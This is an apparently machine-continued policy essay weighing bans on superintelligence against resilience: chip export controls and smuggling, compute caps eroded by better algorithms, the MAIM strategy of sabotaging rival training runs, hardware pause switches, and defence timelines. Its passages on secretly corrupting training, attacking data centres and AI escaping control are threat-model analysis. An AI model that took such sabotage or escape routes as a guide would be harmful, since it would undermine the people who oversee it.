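American export controls made good chips scarce in China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year, whereas Nvidia sells millions. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy ASML's best chipmaking machines. Their output has probably grown since Kessler spoke, and each additional chip they make weakens American control. Under a treaty that included China, inspectors would have to monitor Chinese factories too.

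Some chips also got past the controls. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide because nobody registers chips after their sale. The controls failed once even at the narrowest part of the supply chain, when TSMC made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips after another company placed the orders, according to officials who spoke to the think tank CSIS.

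American authorities suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

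Chinese companies could also rent computing power instead of smuggling chips. A 2023 rule required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, but did not expressly cover renting time on someone else's chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers remotely.

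Changes in US policy made enforcement harder. In May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce a broader Biden-era rule on chip exports, which left doubt about whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences. Officials confirmed that they did only on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it is unclear how many chips such companies bought in the meantime, and data centres could keep using those chips. In January 2026 the government had also relaxed its policy on direct sales to China, replacing a presumption that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026).

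A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the rental gap. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, announced it as a rule on "super intelligence" chips, the administration's term for AI chips in general. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is about 750 H100s' worth, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Data centres that share work count as one, and chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts serving such customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

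The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list and notes that the government simultaneously and formally repealed the Biden rule's controls on exporting model weights.

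The legal doubts about the Fable 5 order apply here too, since BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also points to signs of a split within the government, because the official announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

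It is too early to know how well the rule works. Its threshold would allow a customer to rent 750 H100s. Running at 40% of maximum speed, these would need more than a century to perform Aguirre's 10^27 operations, but they would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 in about 39 days. The threshold is low enough to prevent one Chinese customer from renting enough computing power at a single site to train a frontier model, but enforcing MIRI's treaty would require much closer tracking.

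This record supports part of the uranium comparison, since a few companies do control the chip supply and restricting them had a real effect. The largest gaps came more from governments that wanted both to restrict chips and to sell them than from smugglers. A treaty would remove some of that conflict if China also wanted the limits, but Nvidia and its customers would still lose money.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

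Toner's objection to fixed-capability targets also applies to a fixed cap on computation, because researchers learn to do more with the same number of operations. Suppose that with today's methods a dangerous system would need *K* operations, that the cap is *C*, and that better algorithms divide the amount needed by *g* each year. The system fits under the cap after

log(*K* ÷ *C*) ÷ log *g* years.

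Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that it halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. Nobody knows what *K* is for superintelligence, so 10^29 serves here as an example.

| Cap | *g* = 2.5 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 2.5, but a research ban slows progress to a tenth |
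|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 (Aguirre) | 5 years | 2 years | 50 years |
| 10^24 (MIRI) | 13 years | 5 years | 126 years |

Making the cap a thousand times stricter adds seven and a half years at the slower rate of progress. Restricting research adds far more, which explains why MIRI includes such an intrusive measure. The last column assumes that effort on frontier research falls to a tenth of its previous level and that progress slows in proportion. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut effort to between 1% and 10%, but he calls this speculative. The cut would slow progress much less if AI systems could replace the missing researchers.

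The cap may erode more slowly than the table suggests. Scher cites evidence that some of the most important innovations help less at small scale. Governments could also lower the cap. To keep up with a 2.5-fold yearly improvement, Aguirre's limit would have to fall to about 10^25 after five years. As hardware improves too, the rules would cover smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips. Aguirre accepts that a cap might not stay useful for long. He wants it mainly to buy time for regulation based on what systems can do.

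### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail. Armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and without verification each side would assume the other was cheating. They also oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because China would be unlikely to wait for the result.

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects a stand-off that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would have reason to disable a rival's project because it may let the rival dominate everyone if it succeeds and may kill everyone if it fails. They could start with espionage, then secretly corrupt the training process, then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb it. Building underground would offer little protection,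 because it would take three to five times as long and the project would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal insiders.

MAIM is attractive because it requires no trust or lengthy negotiations. Hendrycks and colleagues say it already describes the situation between the United States and China. To make it safer, they want both countries to agree on what each level of attack means, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only serves ordinary customers.

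But deterrence needs a clear line, and it is hard to tell when ordinary commercial research becomes a bid for dominance. Secret sabotage is also a poor way to send a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend attacks that look like the usual failures of a training run, but a government that blames a software bug will not be deterred. They cite as a precedent Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, but Iran later enriched far more uranium than before.

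A mistaken attack could also start a war between nuclear powers. As with the unilateralist's curse, the state most alarmed by a rival's project would be the one to strike. The last step of MIRI's treaty carries a similar danger, but the treaty's inspectors would at least give governments shared evidence before anyone used force. MAIM is more plausible as a description of what frightened governments might do without a treaty than as an argument against one.

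### Whether governments would keep their promise

Suppose a government believes that building superintelligence has a probability *p* of ending in disaster, and otherwise brings dominance. If it considers the disaster nine times as bad as dominance is good, it expects to gain by building only when *p* is below 10%. But if its rival will build anyway, a government that holds back still risks the disaster and also risks defeat. Two governments that would both prefer a ban may therefore race because neither can tell what the other is doing.

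Aguirre answers that a race would decide only "which nation superintelligence gets first", in the words of Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. If leaders came to believe this, they would have as little reason to cheat on a ban as they have to build mirror bacteria. He points out that no army has created cloned or genetically engineered supersoldiers, though doing so is probably possible. But he concedes that armies chose not to create them, and that the world has a poor record of stopping great powers from getting a technology they badly want. A ban therefore depends on persuading the American and Chinese governments that they could not control superintelligence. Inspections can do little to persuade them of this, though they can reassure governments that already believe it.

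### Monitoring and lost benefits

A research ban would need much more surveillance than a cap on large training runs. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure workplaces without personal phones, sting operations and better lie detectors. He warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This would still be far from Bostrom's panopticon, since it would apply to tens of thousands of specialists, not everyone. Aguirre's plan is milder because officials would see how much computing a company uses but not its data or models.

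A ban would also give up the good that more capable AI might do. Aguirre answers that people could get nearly all of it from "Tool AI", which stays under human control because it is narrow, passive or only moderately capable. His best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer, but argues that humanity can wait and that almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits later.

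That is not true of people who die during the wait. About 60 million people die every year, so even a modest delay in medical progress could lead to a great many deaths. The delay would still be worth it if superintelligence had, say, a one-in-ten chance of killing eight billion people, or an expected 800 million deaths. At Compton's three in a million, the expected deaths would number 24,000, and the delay would be hard to justify on those grounds alone. These figures leave out future generations, whose loss would make extinction much worse. Much also depends on Aguirre's estimate of what Tool AI can do, and his strict cap on general systems might hold back some of the tools he wants.

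### Who would hold the switch

A system that can switch off the world's AI chips would give enormous power to whoever controls it. Aguirre says that by default this would be the company that sells the chips. A government could order the company to use that power, as the Commerce Department did when it forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026. He suggests that chips could require approval from several parties, such as any three out of five. This would stop one country from issuing licences alone. But if three must agree to keep a chip running, any three can turn it off by refusing, so each member would also have to trust the majority not to shut off its chips.

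Aguirre thinks superintelligence would concentrate power far more, whether in a company, a government or the AI itself. This is a good argument for an agency that only inspects, since the agency would have no superintelligence to use against anyone. The argument is weaker for a single international project that builds frontier AI, because a faction that captured the project would gain the most powerful technology in the world. Caplan's worry about a world government with no rivals applies almost unchanged to such a project.

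### If the danger is not real

Superintelligence may be much further away than its opponents fear, or easier to control. Supporters of a ban reply that people can lift a ban later but cannot recall a system that has escaped control. Knowing when to lift it would be difficult, because the Statement on Superintelligence requires broad scientific consensus on safety first, and scientists may not be able to agree about a system that nobody is allowed to build. A ban on mirror bacteria raises the same problem, but it would give up almost no benefits, whereas a mistaken ban on advanced AI could deprive people of large benefits for decades.

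Safety research on smaller models could provide some evidence, as could the kind of mathematical proofs Aguirre hopes for. In the meantime, someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years off could still support registering chips under a treaty, because registration costs little and would make a later cap possible. But they would have little reason to accept a limit that GPT-4 had already exceeded in 2023.

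## Defence without central control

A treaty against superintelligence would give someone the power to switch off other people's computers. Several writers accept that AI could help a few people kill millions, and some accept that it might escape human control, but they regard lasting central control as unworkable or as a catastrophe of its own. They would rather work on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack or accident, whoever caused it. Their aim is to build defences that hold, because the case for restriction depends on the assumption that defences will fail.

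### Buterin's d/acc

The best-known version comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, a network that runs financial and other programs without a central operator. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) called it d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He presents it as a rebranding of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

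Buterin takes extinction by AI seriously, but he also fears permanent tyranny. Rulers of old empires could not watch everyone, and they needed officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. Modern transport made distance less of an obstacle to rulers, and he thinks AI could let them watch everyone. If OpenAI could serve over 100 million customers with 500 employees, a political elite of 500 might control a country with similar tools. A robot army would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Caplan thought a totalitarian regime could last only in a world without free neighbours, but the regime Buterin describes might last because its opponents would have nowhere to hide.

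He also ran nine small social media polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolised by one group with a ten-year head start. A majority chose delay every time, by at least two to one in seven of the polls. People who answer an Ethereum founder's polls don't represent the general public, but the result suggests that some opponents of licensing care more about preventing a monopoly than about getting the technology soon.

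His alternative is to make attacks harder in general, so there is less need for anyone to police them. He credits Switzerland's mountains with helping its decentralised government survive, and wants technology to provide similar protection elsewhere.

| Field | What Buterin would speed up | What it could make less necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Satellite internet, ways to live without long supply chains | Dependence on distant suppliers |
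| Biology | Cleaner indoor air, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection, fast vaccines | Compulsory public-health measures |
| Computing | Hardened operating systems, security chips, zero-knowledge proofs | Surveillance to catch hackers |
| Information | Crowd-written corrections to misleading posts, prediction markets | Censorship |

(A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show, for instance, that she is a citizen without revealing which citizen.)

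Buterin acknowledges that these defences would do little against a hostile superintelligence. He also doubts that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Ethereum's developers, who wanted no single program to run most of their network, needed deliberate effort to reduce the share of the leading one, Prysm, from above 70% to under 45%. An AI that improves itself might pull ahead too quickly for a similar effort to work. His preferred solution is to merge people with machines, starting with brain–computer interfaces, which is far more speculative than filtering the air.

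### A pause button for the world's chips

Buterin went further in January 2025 in *d/acc: one year later* (republished by ChainCatcher as *Vitalik's new article*). He proposed starting with legal liability for harm caused by AI. Some users are too small to hold liable, but Bitcoinist quotes his reply that an AI developer's average customer is large enough, so customers would push developers towards safer products.

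If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want a "soft pause" button. The aim, as quoted by Windows Central, is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical period. Every industrial-scale AI computer would contain a trusted chip that lets the computer run only with three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could shut down one country's computers and leave another's running.

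Buterin's design avoids a problem with Aguirre's three-of-five locks, where a majority could turn against one member. But because it needs signatures from all three bodies, any one of them could stop the world's large AI computers by refusing to sign.

Better algorithms would eventually make up for the computing lost to the pause, though probably not within two years. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given performance in language models halves every eight months. At that rate, algorithms would make up for a 90% cut in about 2.2 years and a 99% cut in about 4.4. Progress should be slower in practice, because researchers also need computers to develop better algorithms.

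One critic objected that only military force could impose such a cut. According to Coinlive, Buterin replied that it would be a daunting task, but that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. Governments would also have to register the hardware and verify its location long before any pause began, which is a larger problem for a believer in decentralisation. That system would remain after the temporary pause ended, and Bostrom's warning about "turnkey totalitarianism" applies to it on a smaller scale.

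By late 2026 Buterin favoured slowing AI down even without an emergency. American voters had just decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and on 8 November he defended the movement against building them, according to Frances (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*. He argued that better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years, "probably sooner", what bigger ones could do in two. By those figures, the slowdown would delay AI by two years at most. He argued that the extra time would help people prepare for cyberattacks and biological risks, and that science would be delayed much less than AI because many other things also hold research back.

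Three weeks later Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, attacked a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option. Under the plan, safety-minded companies would build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is functionally the same as the openly nationalistic case for winning the race, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also argues that if several laboratories followed the plan, each would start to see the others' progress as a threat. He suggests splitting a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no single organisation controls all of them. He says he has only medium confidence in the essay's arguments.

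### Howard on who ends up with the model

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching group fast.ai, made the argument about power more directly in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). If a model is powerful enough to be a weapon, he argues, a licensing system leaves full access with its developer's staff and whoever can command them, while everyone else gets a limited product. The laboratory then attracts people who want power, such as politicians, generals and thieves, and whoever gains access can use the model to extend their lead. Restriction would therefore be most harmful if its supporters are right about how powerful AI will be. Howard compares restriction to the old limits on literacy and voting, which elites also defended as protection against the ignorance of the masses. He would regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the development of models.

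Secret weapons do leak, as he fears. The NSA had a secret tool for exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Windows, until someone stole the tool and published it in April 2017. A month later, criminals or spies used it in WannaCry, a worm that locked computers around the world, and demanded payment to unlock them.

However, publishing a model's weights would help a superpower more than a village, because whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies. There are also options between a monopoly and open access. The technologist Ramez Naam calls concentration of power the greatest risk, but in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) he still thinks that several competing companies with closed models are much less risky than one, with open weights as a further protection. Howard's case is therefore stronger against a single licensed laboratory than against delaying the release of one model's weights.

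### What to do with the interval

Defenders need time, and they get it during what Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the period before a frontier capability becomes widely available. In that period, they know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do.

For cybersecurity, she suggests that governments could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, reward companies for building defensive tools with the best models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she lists screening DNA orders, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, preparing factories to scale up quickly, stockpiling protective equipment and watching for new diseases. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers the lists only as a sketch.

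Limited restrictions, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while, can lengthen the buffer by postponing its end. Forecasting a dangerous capability before it arrives can also lengthen it, by letting defenders start preparing sooner. If open models are eight months behind and evaluators can forecast a capability six months ahead, defenders have fourteen months instead of eight. Toner thought, largely because of OpenAI's early-2025 tests, that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun. The laboratory trial that summer suggests she may have dated its start too early, but antivirals and protective equipment would be useful anyway.

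Her objection to lasting controls does not cover limits at the frontier or the danger of an AI takeover. Export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can limit how many countries or companies build clusters of hundreds of thousands. She thinks controls built into chips are a poor way to stop terrorists but potentially a good way to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Even for misuse, she does not promise that her approach will work. She is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

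### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic about defence and more suspicious of restriction. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute responds to the journalist Derek Thompson. By their account, Thompson agrees that AI has changed the job market slowly so far but disagrees about safety. He thinks that AI keeps acquiring dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that governments must therefore pass extraordinary rules against selling products that are too dangerous.

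Kapoor and Narayanan reply that Thompson never says which rules he wants, and they offer three marks by which to recognise an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that someone else might misuse.
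- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention should have a stronger justification the more of these marks it has. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 had all three. Nobody had shown that the model had caused serious harm, the order restricted Anthropic and its customers instead of attackers, and it came in a private letter.

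Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence for resilience is the history of software security. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks, have for years found far more flaws than any human could. Anyone, including attackers, could download them for free, and they became standard tools of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that there was harm along the way. In the early years of the internet, a 15-year-old could knock leading shopping and search sites offline.

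Society could learn from that boy without suffering great harm. A similar period of adjustment with engineered viruses might kill millions before the defences caught up, so the precedent applies much better to cybersecurity than to biology. Thompson's worry about unforeseen abilities also deserves more weight than the essay gives it, because defenders cannot prepare for a specific threat that nobody has identified. General measures such as backups and clean air are the best answer to this worry, since they work whatever the attacker has discovered.

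To prevent biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the steps an attacker must still take after getting advice, such as obtaining materials and learning laboratory skills. They recommend better screening of synthetic DNA. But compulsory screening is itself a precautionary, technology-specific restriction, and it burdens companies that have done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan say these features are a matter of degree, and well-targeted screening is easy to defend on that basis. So the choice is often between restricting AI and restricting a later step towards an attack.

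### Five stages of one attack

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Markus Anderljung and three colleagues, generalises this idea. It extends the chain that Anderljung had described with Hazell to five stages: someone develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions act on the first two stages, while adaptation is meant to reduce the damage at the other three once a capability has been developed and has spread.

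Take an AI system that helps a gang attack a hospital with ransomware, which locks the hospital's files until it pays.

1. **Avoidance** makes the attack less likely to happen. Police pursue the gangs, and a ban on paying ransoms would make hospitals less profitable targets.
2. **Defence** stops an attempted attack from doing harm. The hospital installs updates promptly and keeps its scanners on a separate network from its office computers.
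3. **Remedy** limits the consequences once files are locked. Staff restore records from offline backups, work on paper in the meantime and send ambulances to a neighbouring hospital.

Avoidance, defence and remedy can greatly reduce damage together even if none of them works very well by itself. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedy prevents 70% of the remaining damage, expected damage falls to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3% of what it would have been.

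Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeat a cycle of three steps: assess the risk, develop a response and put it into practice. For the hospital, testers would try each new model against its systems, engineers would prepare fixes, and managers would pay for them and check that someone had installed them. The last step is easy to neglect. Microsoft released a fix for the WannaCry flaw 59 days before the worm struck. Britain's National Audit Office found that the worm still disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

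The framework is meant to complement restrictions, and it shows where they are still needed. Much of the reduction in harm in the hospital example came from remedy, but there is little remedy for a virus that kills billions.

### How fast defenders move

Open models trail closed ones by roughly three to eight months, so a good defence has to be in place within that time. Software repairs can be quick enough. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices such as the gateways employees use to log in from home, but fully fixed only 54% of them over the year. Attackers are often faster. Of the flaws that the security company VulnCheck newly recorded as exploited in the first quarter of 2025, attackers had used 28% within a day of disclosure.

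The figures differ greatly because different people have to act. Operators of trusted websites fixed most of the FREAK problem in a week, but by November 2026 volunteers and others had repaired only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Repairs take longest when every organisation has to make its own. Replacements for today's public-key encryption, designed to withstand quantum computers, have been US federal standards since August 2024. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that the US government and eight large technology companies were still urging everyone to switch quickly in December 2026.

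Biological defences are slower. The first authorised COVID-19 vaccine came a record 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Governments and vaccine makers have since adopted a goal of 100 days, and Buterin imagines a month from the start of an outbreak to worldwide access.

A rough calculation shows how much those targets would help. Suppose 100 people are infected when the 100 days begin and the number doubles every three days. There are about 100,000 infections after a month, and on paper the virus reaches all eight billion people in 79 days, before the vaccine is ready. If clean air and good masks lengthen the doubling time to twelve days, there are only about 32,000 infections on day 100. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, so these figures are not forecasts. They do suggest that air filters and masks, which work against an unknown virus from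 the first day, would slow the spread enough for a 100-day vaccine to arrive in time.

Recent policy has mostly moved away from this approach. In May 2025 the US health department cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for pandemic flu vaccines, and in August it began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the kind that companies can redesign fastest. It said it was moving the money to methods with a better safety record, including an older one that uses whole inactivated viruses. In December 2025 CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, committed about $54 million to continue Moderna's bird flu work. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed the hardest part, which covers sharing virus samples and the vaccines made from them. The United States left the organisation in January 2026.

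### Who pays

Restriction is easy for a government because issuing an order requires few resources and most of the burden falls on a few AI companies. To build resilience, legislators must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities must do the work. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is why governments neglect resilience. They add that punishing the companies that create a risk is morally satisfying, and that American government has accumulated so many veto points that presidents prefer to act alone.

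So their plan depends on a more capable government, whereas Buterin's tries to depend on government less. Big Think recommends d/acc for that reason, citing a 2025 survey in which 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, down from 73% in 1958. But few private buyers will pay enough for protection that mostly benefits other people. A restaurant that cleans its air protects everyone its customers meet afterwards, and none of those people pay the restaurant. One source of money for d/acc is Balvi, a fund for open-source work on airborne disease that grew out of an accidental windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, in 2021. Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, set up a programme for defensive technology that 80,000 Hours promoted alongside an interview with Buterin. These efforts are useful but tiny compared with the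 cost of protecting every hospital or cleaning the air in every school.

Liability could raise more money for defence. If AI developers had to pay for some of the damage their models helped cause, their insurers would have a reason to fund defences. That would not work for a catastrophe too costly for any company to cover.

### Where attack is cheap or no defence exists

Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempted attacks. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%, but with 300 it is 95%. Cheap AI increases both the number of attempts and the skill behind them. The defence still prevents nearly all the damage if each successful attack shuts one hospital for a week, but it mostly just delays the harm if a single success starts a pandemic that nobody can stop.

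Some people hope that defenders will always have better AI than attackers, so that each new model can protect against what the previous one made possible. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. It is plausible for finding software flaws but less plausible for a virus, because a vaccine designed on a computer still has to be made and given to people.

Buterin has responded directly to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. According to CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, he wants open defensive technology that keeps pace with offence, and rules that force technology to spread so that power does not concentrate. This may be right for most dangerous technologies, but Buterin, like Tabarrok, still has to show that good enough defences will exist. Scientists know of no adequate defence against mirror bacteria, and publishing the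 recipe would only let more people start the disaster.

The more careful supporters of openness allow for exceptions. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. In 2023 Buterin wondered whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI, combined with compulsory open source for everything else, might be more popular than licensing a few companies. Buterin's approach would still need enforcement, but nobody would hold the banned technology.

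### Agreement on short delays

Much of the dispute disappears once people say how long a restriction should last. When Toner presses supporters of AI nonproliferation, she often finds that they mean a delay of a year or two for open releases and better protection against theft. They talk about terrorists because fear of an AI takeover sounds eccentric, which makes them appear to demand permanent control. She also supports the short delay. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release can give defenders time, and that limiting access might help in the short run. Buterin would go as far as shutting down most of the world's AI computing for a year or two.

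AI companies have begun to accept delays as well. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Dario Amodei wrote in an essay published on 30 November that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and will postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow AI that builds better AI, so it does not by itself give hospitals early access or hold back open weights. Defences can also take longer than these waits. Fourteen days is less than half the median time that organisations in Verizon's report took to fix a flaw, and even 90 days is shorter than the most ambitious official target for a vaccine.

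The two camps disagree about what should end a delay. Toner expects a capability to spread whatever governments do, so she would have defenders start work at once and accept that the time will run out. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep terrorists away from a catastrophic capability indefinitely. A government could instead tie the end of a delay to progress, for example by holding back a model's weights until hospitals had fixed nine in ten of the serious flaws the model had found. Everyone who wants the model would then have a reason to help with the repairs, but anyone who wants to keep it to themselves would have a reason to delay them, so the rule would also need a final date.
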